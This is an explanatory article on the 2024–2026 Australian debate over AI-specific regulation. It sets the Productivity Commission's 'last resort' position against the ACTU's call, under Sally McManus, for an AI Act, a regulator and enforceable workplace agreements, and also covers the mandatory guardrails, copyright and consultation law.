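# Sally McManus and the Productivity Commission on AI-specific regulation in Australia

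## McManus, the unions and the Productivity Commission

In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the federal government on economic policy, recommended that the government write laws specific to artificial intelligence only as a last resort. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), whose secretary was Sally McManus, wanted a national AI Act, a regulator to enforce it, and a say for workers before employers introduce AI. A government plan, published in September 2024 but not enacted, fell between these positions. It proposed "mandatory guardrails", ten compulsory duties for organisations that build or use high-risk AI, and the Commission wanted work on it paused. The debate was still going in November 2026, when the government announced a regulator and mandatory safeguards for the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

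The ACTU is the peak body of the Australian union movement. Workers join individual unions, which affiliate to the ACTU, choose its leaders and settle its policy at a congress. McManus became secretary in 2017. According to SBS News' *ACTU leaders Sally McManus and Michele O'Neil to step aside* (2026), she and the ACTU's president, Michele O'Neil, announced on 27 July 2026 that they would make way for younger leaders, and McManus would finish at the end of August. Melissa Donnelly succeeded her as secretary. McManus led the ACTU throughout the Commission's inquiry but left before the November announcement. Joseph Mitchell, one of the ACTU's assistant secretaries, made many of its public statements on AI.

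The Productivity Commission cannot make or block laws, and the government is free to ignore its recommendations. An Act of Parliament protects its independence, and it takes public submissions. It does not usually choose the subjects of its inquiries. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, requested this one in terms of reference that the Commission received on 13 December 2024 and reprinted in its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). He asked for five inquiries, one for each "pillar" of the government's productivity agenda, the third of which was data and digital technology. His reason was that Australian productivity had grown more slowly in the decade to 2020 than in any decade for 60 years, and he counted the slower spread of new technology among the causes.

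He asked for reforms that would raise productivity, with estimates of the gains and, where possible, how they would be distributed across households. His request does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "safety". The Commission chose to make AI regulation a large part of its answer. It had published three research papers on AI in February 2024, including one on the difficulty of regulating it.

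### The mandatory guardrails proposal

The guardrails came from a different minister, Ed Husic, who held the industry and science portfolio. He released the proposal in September 2024, as the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) reported. A temporary group of experts in law, ethics and technology had advised on it. Consultation ran for a month, and the government had put 275 submissions online by 17 October, according to Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) in *Taking responsibility*.

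The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' 2024 proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, sets out the case for new regulation. Australia's privacy, consumer, discrimination and workplace laws, among others, already apply to AI. The department argued that legislators drafted many of these laws assuming that a human makes the decision, that most of them deal with harm after it has happened, and that they tend to bind the business using a system but not the company that built it. It proposed adding duties that apply earlier. It also cited a 2023 Productivity Commission report in support of matching the rules to the level of risk, so the two bodies had some common ground.

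An organisation developing or deploying high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying with the rules;
2. run a risk management process;
3. secure the system, and manage the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the model before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and step in;
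6. tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with an AI system, and when AI has produced the content in front of them;
7. give people whom the system harms a way to challenge its use or results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment, which certifies that the system complies, before putting it on the market.

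A "deployer" here is anyone who uses an AI system to provide a product or service, including for internal purposes, so an employer that buys recruitment software would count. The text gives workers little beyond the general rights to notice and complaint. Under the second duty, the department wrote only that "consideration should also be given to including workers" when an organisation assesses AI in the workplace. This is much weaker than a duty to consult, and weaker still than the enforceable agreements that the ACTU later proposed.

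#### What counted as high risk

The department proposed two ways to class AI as high-risk, one of which depends on how it is used. An organisation would consider possible harm to a person's rights, to their physical or mental health, and to their legal position or something similarly significant. It would also consider harm to groups, including to the collective rights of cultural groups, and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. It would then assess how severe and widespread the harm might be, taking into account its likelihood and anything the organisation has done to reduce it.

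Organisations would apply these principles to themselves. The European Union and Canada had instead drawn up lists of high-risk uses. A list is easier to follow but can include harmless tools in a listed field. The department asked respondents which approach they preferred. Some of its worked examples came from the workplace. Software that decides whether an applicant is suitable for a job would be high-risk. Automated rostering could be high-risk, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties. So could a system that monitors staff and informs decisions about their employment. Software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not be.

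The other route covers general-purpose models, which can be used or adapted for many purposes, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Nobody can list all the uses of such a model in advance, so a test based on use does not work. The department was not entirely consistent about which models this route should cover. It first described a category for "advanced, highly-capable" models only, and later proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, but asked the public whether that was right. One alternative was a computing threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Developers of general-purpose models would have to test them for dangerous capabilities, and anyone training a very large model with potentially dangerous abilities would have to tell the government.

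#### Three ways to put the duties into law

The department did not decide how to put the guardrails into law. Its first option was to add them to existing laws, sector by sector. Businesses and regulators know those laws, and the government could learn as it went. But each regulator could act only within its own statute, some might not make AI a priority, and a company working in several sectors could face several versions of the same duty.

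The second option was framework legislation, in which one Act would contain the definitions and the guardrails. The Act would take effect only as Parliament amended other laws to refer to it. This would make the definitions consistent, but enforcement would stay with existing regulators, who would gain no new powers and so still could not act against developers their current powers don't cover.

Option three was a stand-alone AI Act with its own enforcement and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with a larger role. Only this option would cover developers across the whole economy. Establishing the regulator would take time and money, and the Act risked duplicating rules that already work, which the department hoped to limit with exemptions for fields such as medical devices. The department recommended none of the three options, but it was most critical of the first,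 which it expected to worsen existing gaps.

#### The voluntary standard

Alongside the proposal, the government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, also with ten guardrails. The first nine closely match the mandatory list, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard*. The tenth calls for continuing engagement with the people a system affects, instead of the conformity assessment in the mandatory version. The standard also covers every organisation in the AI supply chain, whatever the risk, and carries no penalty. A company that followed it would do much of the same work without having to certify the result. *The 10 guardrails* notes that the department condensed the standard into guidance with six practices in October 2025.

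### AI-specific and technology-neutral law

Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications for one job and uses a program to choose twenty people to interview. The program was trained on the company's past hiring, and it marks women down. The department cites a similar real case, in which Amazon scrapped a recruiting program that favoured men. A ban on sex discrimination in hiring covers the retailer's case, just as it would if a manager had sorted the applications by hand. The ban is technology-neutral because it addresses the harm whatever tool causes it.

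AI-specific law applies because the tool is AI. The guardrails would require the developer to test the program before selling it, and the retailer to tell applicants about it and give them a way to contest the result. Those duties would apply even if the program treated everyone fairly.

Lorraine Finlay, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, told a Senate inquiry in 2024 that discrimination law already extends to new technology. She advised adapting existing law first and then adding specific rules for any remaining gaps, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the inquiry's report. But discrimination can be hard to prove, because a woman whom the program rejects may not know that a program was involved, and even if she does, she may have no way to find out how it ranked her. One of the main arguments from the Department of Industry,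 Science and Resources was that people need some transparency before they can use the rights they already have. This is a good argument for a duty to disclose, but it less obviously justifies the other nine duties.

People often confuse this distinction with the timing of regulation or the choice of statute. Technology-neutral law can apply before any harm occurs, as Australia's rules for therapeutic goods do when they require safety checks before a product goes on sale. All three of the department's options would have created AI-specific duties, including the first, which needed no AI Act, so someone can oppose an AI Act and still support AI-specific rules.

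Opinion was divided along these lines well before the Commission reported. In the government's 2023 consultation on AI, industry groups mostly wanted existing laws strengthened, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or an Act like the EU's.

### The unions' call for AI legislation

The ACTU gave evidence to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 21 May 2024. Unions for shop workers, transport workers and university staff did so the same day. In the statement the ACTU (2024) released for the hearing, Mitchell described employers hiring and firing by algorithm, constant surveillance, companies taking creative work, and discrimination by "bosses' bots". He wanted workers to be at the centre of decisions about how to regulate AI and to share in any productivity gains. The statement did not name a particular law.

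The ACTU was more definite in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its policy for its 2024 Congress. It called for a National Artificial Intelligence Authority and for enforcement through "legally binding mechanisms, not through voluntary codes". It also said workers in some fields, such as medical decision-making, should have the right to refuse AI altogether.

Yet much of that policy concerns ordinary workplace law. The unions wanted a review of the Fair Work Act, the main federal employment statute, so that disputes over AI could go to arbitration. They also wanted employers to consult before making a final decision, and unfair dismissal and discrimination law to hold employers responsible when software makes or influences a decision. Several of these changes would amend technology-neutral law, which is the sort of reform the Commission prefers. Unlike the Commission, the unions also wanted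 a dedicated authority and started from workers' rights.

Mitchell argued for the authority at a separate House of Representatives inquiry into digital workplaces. In *Union backs EU-style AI authority for Australia*, the journalist Brandon How reported Mitchell's argument that without a whole-of-government approach, gaps between laws could leave workers exposed when employers use AI to recruit, promote or dismiss.

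The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Labor's Tony Sheldon, largely sided with the unions. Its final report, published in November 2024, recommended dedicated, whole-of-economy legislation on high-risk uses of AI, according to FST Media's *FSU backs Senate Committee's key AI enforcement recommendations*. Such legislation amounts to the department's third option. The ACTU's *Unions welcome plans to protect workers from AI misuse* (2024) highlighted two other proposals, a positive duty on employers to identify and reduce the risks of AI and a right for workers to take part in consultation on new systems. Two senators from the opposition Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds, insisted in their *Dissenting report* that any framework should protect security and democratic institutions without getting in the way of the opportunities AI offers.

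Chalmers's terms of reference reached the Commission seventeen days after the ACTU welcomed the Senate report. The government was by then consulting on compulsory AI duties through one department while asking, through another minister, how to make the economy grow faster. The Australian Government (2026) did not formally respond to the senators until March 2026.

The Nightly's *Unions call for worker-centric AI laws* reports that the ACTU planned to use talks with the industry department to seek coordinated action across the economy. By July 2025, the unions were calling for a national Artificial Intelligence Act and a new regulator to back compulsory consultation and enforceable agreements in each workplace, according to iTnews' *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs*. The Productivity Commission released its interim report on 5 August.

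## The Commission's case for AI-specific law as a last resort

In its interim report, the Productivity Commission concluded that AI-specific law should be a last resort. It argued that AI will make Australia considerably richer and that most of the harm AI can do is of a familiar kind. It also argued that new rules, or even the prospect of them, discourage investment, and that a country that imports much of its AI has good reason to follow other countries' rules.

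### How much AI is worth

Published estimates of how much AI will add to multifactor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from its labour and capital combined, range from 0.5% to 13% over the next decade. After examining the studies' assumptions, the Commission thought a gain above 2.3%, or about 0.23 percentage points a year, was likely. It roughly calculated that this would raise labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, by about 4.3% and add $116 billion to GDP over the decade. The Commission acknowledged considerable uncertainty about the size of the effect. In the final report it added that even a gain of 0.5% would be worth about $26 billion.

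Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) wrote *Submission to the Productivity Commission* for the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney. They objected that the Commission had estimated the dollar value of the benefits but not of the harms. Australians lost more than $2 billion to scams in 2024, and losses rose by over 25% in early 2025. They attributed this increase to AI and estimated that it added around $500 million a year in costs. They also cited Robodebt, an automated government scheme for recovering welfare debts, while acknowledging that it did not use AI. The government expected the scheme to save $1.7 billion but ended up paying $2.4 billion to the people affected.

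The scam estimate is rough, and over ten years it would come to about $5 billion, far less than $116 billion. But we can't learn much about regulation from either total, because the guardrails would not have eliminated all of the gain or prevented all of the harm. We would need to know how much investment they would have deterred and how much harm they would have prevented. Davis and colleagues asked for a cost-benefit comparison of different approaches to regulation, but the final report's chapter on AI regulation does not contain one.

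A national total also does not show who gains. The Commission cited a forecast that AI would create 11 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and displace 9 million, and it noted some economists' concern that AI could reduce workers' share of income. It thought the government might need to help people retrain if many lost their jobs. It later cited modelling by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, which predicted job losses at first and additional jobs afterwards.

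### Whether the risks are new

People faked images and manipulated public opinion long before AI, but AI lets them do it cheaply and on a large scale. The Commission concluded that regulators should concentrate on the risk AI adds and not treat these as wholly new problems.

That is reasonable, but existing law may still struggle with harms that predate AI. According to the Productivity Commission, the ADM+S Centre told the inquiry that AI systems are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply. Discrimination in hiring, for instance, is harder to prove when a program does it.

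The argument is weakest for the most capable models. The Commission's list of AI harms, taken from the International AI Safety Report, includes biological attacks and "loss of control", in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. But the examples it gave to argue that few risks are new were energy use, copyright infringement, deepfakes and the manipulation of opinion. It did not identify an existing Australian law that would deal with loss of control.

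### Rules, uncertainty and investment

The Commission's main evidence that regulation can stifle innovation was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It cited studies finding that European firms cut data storage by 26% compared with American firms, that venture investment in technology fell by 24%, and that the number of new apps entering the global market halved. The Commission cautioned that most of this evidence is short-term and that firms may since have adapted. Davis and colleagues wrote that there is "little, if any, evidence" that such laws stifle innovation, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Their stronger criticism was that the Commission had ignored the harms the GDPR has probably prevented.

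The Commission also argued that the mere threat of regulation can delay investment. The AIIA, a technology industry association, described a "wait-and-see" effect. The software company MYOB wanted to know the timetable for the guardrails and where legal responsibility would fall. Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". The government could have answered MYOB's questions by either passing the guardrails or dropping them. The Commission thought passing them would make matters worse, because the new rules would overlap with old ones and courts might have to interpret them. It wanted the government to declare AI-specific law a last resort, so that businesses could largely rule out a costly economy-wide Act. But it admitted it did not know how much these worries had reduced investment.

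In a joint paper by HTI and the e61 Institute, *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) used the same link between certainty and investment to argue that good regulation can raise productivity. A business that adopts AI may have to retrain staff, reorganise work and buy equipment, and it cannot easily recover that money if the rules change. Leaving AI alone might speed up adoption for a while, but serious harm could then provoke hurried legislation, and state governments might write their own conflicting rules. Yet Brennan and colleagues thought detailed AI-specific law would become inflexible as the technology changed. They preferred technology-neutral law, enforced by well-resourced regulators, with exceptions only where there is a strong case. On this question they are closer to the Commission than to the ACTU.

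### Following other countries' rules

Australian developers want to sell their products overseas, and much of the AI that Australians use is made overseas. The Commission therefore wanted Australia to be a "regulation taker", keeping its rules consistent with international ones. But countries have not agreed on international rules. In August 2025 the Commission described AI-specific regulation as still rare: the EU had its AI Act, Japan's law had no penalties and Canada's bill had stalled.

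For its final report, the Commission surveyed the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Places with broad AI-specific laws accounted for about 35% of the group's GDP, those with narrow laws for 16%, and those with none for 49%. Of the 38 countries, 23 had a broad law, but 22 of those were EU members under the same Act. The Commission now wrote of a lack of consensus.

Being a regulation taker is therefore a reason for Australia to make its rules compatible with foreign ones, but only a weak reason to have none. An Australian law modelled on the EU's would also be compatible. Davis and colleagues added that Australians cannot assume other countries' rules will protect them, because the United States and the EU are going in different directions.

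### The gap analysis and the last-resort test

A gap analysis is a review of one area of law, ideally by the regulator that already knows it. The Commission wanted each review to answer three questions:

1. How do people use AI in this area, or how will they soon, and does this increase the risk of serious harm compared with what would happen without AI?
2. Who is in a position to influence that risk?
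3. Does existing law deal with it, and if not, would an amendment or better enforcement be enough?

If a gap remained, the government could consider AI-specific law only where existing regulation could not be adapted sufficiently and technology-neutral regulation was not feasible.

The Commission sorted high-risk uses of AI into three classes. Existing law, perhaps with changes, can control the first class, which might include privacy problems. New technology-neutral law can control the second. The Commission's example was a 2024 Act against sharing sexual images of people without their consent, which covers AI deepfakes because it applies to both real and fake images. The third class, for which the Commission gave no example, consists of uses for which the reviews find no technology-neutral solution.

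The Commission wanted work on the guardrails to stop until agencies had finished their reviews and the government had acted on them. It asked for urgency but set no deadline, so the pause could have lasted for years. The four public reviews it listed covered health care, therapeutic goods, consumer law and copyright, but not employment.

Davis and colleagues supported gap analysis but thought reviewing all of Australian law would be too large a task and unnecessary. They proposed a quick review of the areas of greatest risk while the government drafted framework legislation, the second of the industry department's three options. The Productivity Commission replied that the guardrails would then have been designed without the reviews' findings.

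### The medical-device example

The Commission approved of the guardrails as voluntary guidance, especially for small businesses without their own risk procedures. It objected to making them compulsory because they would apply to every high-risk use, even where other regulation could control the risk better. It also objected that general-purpose models above a certain capability level would automatically count as high-risk, which could include common chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In both cases, a company might have to follow two sets of rules to achieve the same result.

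The Commission seems to have misunderstood one proposed measure of capability. It described the unit as the number of calculations a system can perform per second, but the department's possible thresholds were based on the total number of calculations used to train a model, which indicates the size of the training run rather than the speed of the computer.

The Commission used medical devices to illustrate the duplication. For example, a company that wants to sell software that looks for tumours in scans must already satisfy the rules of the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. According to the Commission, the TGA found in a 2025 review that those rules closely parallel all ten guardrails. If the guardrails became compulsory, the company would have to demonstrate much the same things twice, and patients would be no safer.

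This is a good argument for exempting medical devices, as the department had already suggested, but a weaker one against the guardrails in general. If anything, it suggests that companies can cope with such duties, since makers of medical devices already do.

By contrast, no regulator approves the retailer's hiring program before the retailer uses it. Discrimination law is usually enforced only after a rejected applicant complains. Employers must consult staff about major workplace changes, but unions dispute whether that law is adequate for AI, and it does not help someone who has only applied for a job. Close parallels to the guardrails on testing, disclosure and certification would be much harder to find for the hiring program.

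Hiring may still not need AI-specific law. Parliament could pass a technology-neutral law requiring employers to check any selection method for bias, whether software or interviews, and to explain it to applicants. But someone would have to examine employment law to find out whether AI-specific law is needed, as the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) examined the law it administers. Even in its well-regulated field, the TGA found that the definitions of terms such as "manufacturer" might need amending.

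### The response in August 2025

The day after the interim report came out, Joseph Mitchell said in the ACTU's *PC Report proposes to sell out Australian workers and their industries* (2025) that the Commission wanted to make Australia "a mini version of the United States", where technology companies would take the benefits. His more substantial point was that AI raises productivity only when trained, supported and fairly paid people use it well. The ACTU added that employers introduce AI most effectively when they consult workers and design the changes with them, but it did not name the research behind this.

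Brennan and colleagues also thought the gains depend on skills and reorganisation, so this part of the ACTU's case has support from outside the unions. The ACTU went too far when it accused the Commission of completely ignoring people's concerns about job security and privacy, since the interim report discusses both. But none of the three draft recommendations on AI dealt with jobs, training or how to share the gains.

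Employers were much happier with the Commission's position. O'Neill (2025) reported in *'Tech bros get all the benefits'* that Innes Willox, chief executive of the Australian Industry Group (Ai Group), an employers' association, wanted the law to regulate behaviour and "not technology". Willox pointed out that a business may not misrepresent its products whether it uses a fax machine or AI. This approach works well for misleading advertising, because customers can often tell when a product is not what the seller promised, but bias in a hiring program is harder to spot.

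McManus gave her views two weeks later at the Economic Reform Roundtable, a three-day meeting of business, union and government leaders in Canberra. She argued for an approach centred on workers and said she was not calling for "over-regulating" AI, according to SBS's *Australia may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'*. The ACTU still wanted an AI Act, but McManus said it cared more about a fair outcome than a specific mechanism, Shteyman reported in *Arts sector poised to benefit from AI content deal*. "We don't want people's jobs completely destroyed," she said, though she also thought AI could be "a superpower for all of us".

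That week the Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision to cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank admitted it had been wrong to think it no longer needed the roles.

McManus's position left more room for agreement than Mitchell's statement had. If the outcome matters more than the mechanism, the ACTU could accept technology-neutral law that protected workers well enough. The two sides still disagree about what to do while nobody knows whether it will. The Commission would hold back AI-specific law until reviews show a gap, whereas the ACTU wanted new protections in place before employers bring in the technology.

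Jim Chalmers adopted the Commission's method but had not yet accepted its conclusion. He promised a gap analysis to find out whether existing legislation was enough or the government needed "one overarching bill", according to AdNews' *Unions to negotiate with freebooting AI scrapers* (2025).

### What changed in the final report

The Commission sent Chalmers its final report on 10 December 2025, after receiving more than 700 submissions on the interim report. By then, the government had published a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing law, so little work on AI-specific regulation remained to be paused.

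| | Interim report, August 2025 | Final report, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Second condition for AI-specific law | Technology-neutral regulation is not feasible | It is not feasible, or it cannot adequately reduce the risk of harm |
| Mandatory guardrails | A separate recommendation to pause them | No separate recommendation; named as an example of law that should be a last resort |
| EU AI Act | Not named in the recommendations | Named as another example |

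The new wording of the second condition makes AI-specific law easier to justify. Under the draft, a technology-neutral rule on hiring could have ruled out an AI-specific one just by being feasible, even if the neutral rule did little for rejected applicants. The final version also lets the government consider whether the neutral rule works well enough. The Productivity Commission had already reasoned this way in the body of the interim report, so the change made its recommendation consistent with its argument.

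Other parts of the final report were harder on the guardrails, adding a third objection that they regulate processes such as testing and record-keeping and so do not directly prevent harm. The same objection would apply to the TGA's rules, which include closely similar processes, but the Commission does not object to those. HTI and the ADM+S Centre argued that the guardrails would help people enforce existing laws. The Commission answered that this is not true of all laws, which leaves open that it is true of some.

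It also described four kinds of gap that a review might find. AI may create a new harm, or make a rare one common. A law may cover the harm but be unclear about AI, as with the definition of "manufacturer" in consumer law. AI may make an existing offence, such as fraud, much more frequent. Or AI may make it hard to establish who is legally responsible, for instance because nobody can see how a system reached its decision. The hiring program could fall into this last group. The Commission accepted that some such problems might need AI-specific law.

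The Commission still assessed the need for AI-specific law one use at a time. That approach suits hiring software better than general-purpose models, which the department had proposed regulating separately.

### Copyright

The copyright dispute reversed the usual positions. Unions defended an existing, technology-neutral law, while parts of the technology industry wanted to relax it to help AI developers.

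Developers copy books, music, websites and other works to train a model, and in Australia they generally need the copyright owners' permission. A text and data mining exception would let them copy without permission. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission asked for views on such an exception but did not recommend one. It noted that copying would still have to be "fair", and it doubted that the change would bring the training of large models to Australia. Smaller models, such as those built by research institutions, were more likely to benefit.

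Much of this was lost in the public argument. In Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's *ABC Radio Interview*, the presenter said the Commission had recommended letting technology companies use the material without paying. Mitchell had at first objected, accurately, to the Commission's "extensive canvassing" of an exception. A day later, the ACTU's *Unions and media bosses align on protecting creative workers and their industries* (2025) accused the Commission of repeating the industry's calls for one. The ACTU wanted copyright protections kept and made "fit for an AI age", so it was open to strengthening the law, while News Corp Australia wanted no change.

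At the Roundtable, McManus and Scott Farquhar, the chair of the Tech Council of Australia, agreed to work on a way of paying creators. According to Information Age's *Tech giants, unions strike AI copyright payment deal*, McManus called the agreement a "significant shift" and said the aim was to make sure "people are actually paid for what they produce". The Tech Council's chief executive, Damian Kassabgi, was more cautious and said the details needed more work. The two sides had agreed to negotiate but had not settled the price or who would pay.

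The government ruled out the exception on 26 October 2025, according to the News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group. The recording industry body ARIA (2026) took the decision as confirmation that commercial developers must get permission to train on copyrighted work. However, Australian copyright law does not apply to copying overseas, where most training happens.

In December the Commission backed away from the idea and said it was too early to change copyright law. Developers were already making deals with large copyright owners, such as OpenAI's agreement with News Corp. Licensing the open web was much harder, since there are over 200 million active websites and each is worth very little to a developer. The Commission did not know whether a market for this material would emerge, how foreign courts would rule or how AI would affect creators' incentive to produce new work. It recommended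 monitoring these questions for three years, then holding an independent review if they remained unresolved.

This was consistent with the Commission's advice on AI regulation, to keep existing law until there is evidence that it fails. But the effect of waiting depends on whom existing law protects. Creators keep the right under copyright to refuse the use of their work, at least in Australia, but employers remain free to use hiring programs, and job applicants have to find out for themselves what went wrong.

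The government reopened the copyright question in 2026. So (2026) reported in *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* that AI companies proposed a fund for creative workers in July, and that Anthropic was pushing for a legal way to train its models in Australia. According to the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that month that using Australian work without the artist's control, including over its price, was theft. Yet by October ministers were reportedly considering legal protection for developers that paid into a fund or made a set number of deals. The News/Media Alliance called this a text and data mining exception "in all but name".

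Campaigners who helped stop a similar plan in Britain warned Australia against it (Stan, 2026, *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia*). A former chair of Australia's competition regulator preferred licensing negotiations or court action, and warned of a constitutional challenge (Australasian Lawyer, 2026, *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms*). By early December, a parliamentary committee had supported payment for creators whose work trains AI, and a large law firm was exploring a class action (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators' work*).

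## What McManus and the ACTU want for AI at work

On 29 July 2025, a week before the Productivity Commission released its interim report, the ACTU proposed requiring employers to reach an "AI Implementation Agreement" with their workforce before introducing new AI technology. Each agreement would include guarantees on job security, training and retraining, openness about the technology in use, and workers' privacy and data, according to the ACTU's *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025). The ACTU wanted a national AI Act and a National AI Authority to back the agreements.

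The ACTU did not define job security. The term could mean a ban on redundancies, which would remove much of the saving from some AI systems, or just a promise to look for other work for affected workers.

An employer without an agreement would lose access to government contracts and to funding such as research and development incentives. The United Workers Union, which has 150,000 members, reproduces a narrower version of the proposal in its submission, *Productivity Commission 5 Pillars Inquiry* (2025), in which governments would withhold only AI-related funding. A cleaning company that rosters its staff with AI could lose a contract to clean government offices under the July version, but would probably keep it under the narrower one.

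Joseph Mitchell presented the proposal and made most of the detailed case for it, though it was the policy of the ACTU, which McManus led. The nurses' union's *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (ANMF, 2025) attributes some of the same words to McManus, but the ACTU's release and that day's news agency report, *Unions call for stricter AI restrictions in workplaces* (Michael West Media, 2025), credit them to Mitchell.

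### Consultation, agreement and veto

If a home-care provider wants to use software to write its rosters, the law could give its workers anything from advance notice to the power to stop the plan.

| Workers' position | What the employer must do first | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Told | Announce the software | The employer |
| Consulted | Explain the plan, hear workers' views and consider them | The employer |
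| Agreement required | Settle terms with the workforce | Both sides together, or an arbitrator if the law provides one |
| Veto | Obtain the workers' consent | The workers, if they want to stop it |

The ACTU described its proposal both as compelling employers to consult and as requiring them to reach an agreement. These are very different duties, because an employer that listens to its staff, disagrees and goes ahead has consulted them without reaching an agreement.

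The proposal therefore requires agreement, but the ACTU's July release did not explain what happens when the two sides cannot agree. If nobody can break the deadlock, workers can veto the software by refusing to sign. Neither side would have a veto if the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, could impose terms. The ACTU may have had arbitration in mind, since its 2024 Congress policy had asked for it in disputes over AI.

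A right to refuse AI belongs to the individual, so a nurse could decline to use a diagnostic tool while the hospital kept it for everyone else. The ACTU's 2024 policy supported such a right in some fields, including medical decision-making, but the July 2025 proposal left it out.

The United Workers Union wanted something similar for surveillance, arguing that employers should collect biometric data, such as facial scans, only from workers who opt in, and should not punish anyone who refuses. It also wanted workers to be able to ban forms of surveillance that invade their privacy or cause harm. This power would be a true veto, but it would cover a much narrower range of technology than the ACTU's agreements.

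### Section 205 and the consultation clauses

Australian employers already have to consult their staff about some changes, and the main legal dispute is whether this requirement is enough for AI. In its final report, the Productivity Commission pointed to section 205 of the Fair Work Act, which requires every enterprise agreement to contain a consultation clause. Enterprise agreements set pay and conditions at a particular employer or group of employers. Modern awards, which set minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, contain similar clauses.

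The ACTU and the United Workers Union told the Productivity Commission that section 205 was insufficient for AI, while the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI) and the Business Council of Australia took the opposite view. The Commission noted the disagreement but did not say who was right.

Section 205, as set out in a 2020 Federal Court of Australia judgment, requires an employer to consult about "a major workplace change that is likely to have a significant effect" on employees and about changes to their regular roster or ordinary hours. The Fair Work Commission writes a model clause that applies when an enterprise agreement lacks a proper one. Australian Business Lawyers & Advisors' *Fair Work Commission determines model terms for enterprise agreements* (2025) explains that the model is a fallback, not a minimum standard. Unions and employers can therefore negotiate a different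 clause as long as it satisfies the Act.

The current model clause dates from February 2025. Under the Fair Work Commission's *Model terms for enterprise agreements and copied State instruments* (2025), an employer must consult staff on new technology once it "has made a definite decision to introduce a major change". While drafting the clause, the Commission identified this wording as a significant issue in the submissions it received. The alternative was to require consultation as soon as an employer "proposes" a major change. The Commission kept the later trigger, so an employer can choose an AI system before it has to consult staff.

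#### How well the clause fits AI

The clause works best when an employer replaces a group of workers all at once, as the Commonwealth Bank planned to do when it announced 45 call-centre job cuts. The bank abandoned the plan while facing public criticism and a Fair Work Commission hearing, according to *Australian unions strike deal with Microsoft to oversee AI transformation* (2026), published by the socialist website WSWS. Existing workplace law evidently let the union take its complaint to the commission, but only after the bank had announced the cuts.

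Gradual adoption is harder. An office might buy ordinary software whose supplier later adds a writing assistant, then automatic summaries, and a year later a tool that scores employees' phone calls. Possibly none of these updates is a major change by itself, though their combined effect could be large, and the employer may never make a "definite decision" about AI.

It is unclear whether closer monitoring counts as a significant effect under award clauses. In early 2024 the supermarket company Woolworths introduced a performance program in which software estimated how long each warehouse task should take. Workers told the United Workers Union that they risked discipline if they did not achieve 100% of the target speed. One, with over 30 years in the industry, was given 40 minutes for an order that he thought could take 70, and said there had been "no consultation at all" about the new standards.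 Award clauses usually list dismissals, changed hours, retraining and restructured jobs as examples of significant effects, but not closer monitoring, so workers might have to persuade the tribunal that it counts.

The Woolworths workers instead won protection through 17 days of industrial action in November and December 2024. Among other things, they obtained a clause that stops the company from disciplining them for how fast they work. Current law therefore lets workers bargain over AI, but these workers gave up wages to do it, and a less organised workforce might not have succeeded.

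Automated rostering looks like an easier case, because section 205 mentions rosters. The model clause also applies earlier to changes in regular rosters and hours, when the employer proposes them. But the home-care workers in the union's submission no longer have much of a regular roster. Local staff used to prepare their rosters two weeks ahead. Now an app recalculates the cheapest route between clients whenever someone cancels, and a worker's whole day can change overnight. The switch to this software should probably have triggered consultation, but it is much less clear that each later reshuffle does, because the clause is written for a settled roster that an employer occasionally changes.

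Whether AI is a major change under the Fair Work Act also "remains unsettled", according to *Chapter 5* of the report from the House of Representatives inquiry into digital workplaces. Employers first judge whether the effect is significant. Workers who disagree can go to the Fair Work Commission, which can also decide whether any consultation was adequate. But workers need to know about a system before they can dispute it, and the legal scholar Alysia Blackham told the inquiry that many learn of automated decisions or surveillance only after being subjected to them or dismissed.

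An employer may also be unable to consult properly even when it tries. Nicole McPherson of the Finance Sector Union described an insurer that used AI to change rosters but could not tell staff what data the changes were based on or why they were necessary. Requiring consultation earlier would not have helped those workers unless the insurer also had to understand its software.

The unions therefore have a good case that the consultation clauses have gaps, but a weaker case for AI-specific law. The Parliament of Australia's *The Future of Work* (2025) recommended a stronger duty to consult about major changes, starting before new technology arrives and continuing once it is in use. The consultation would also cover whether the technology suits its purpose and whether it puts workers at an unfair disadvantage. Such a duty needs no definition of AI, and consultation that continued after a rostering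 app arrived could deal with problems like those in home care. Gradual adoption could still escape the duty, because it would apply only to major changes. The recommendation would satisfy the Productivity Commission's last-resort test more easily than the ACTU's proposal, but employers would still make the final decision.

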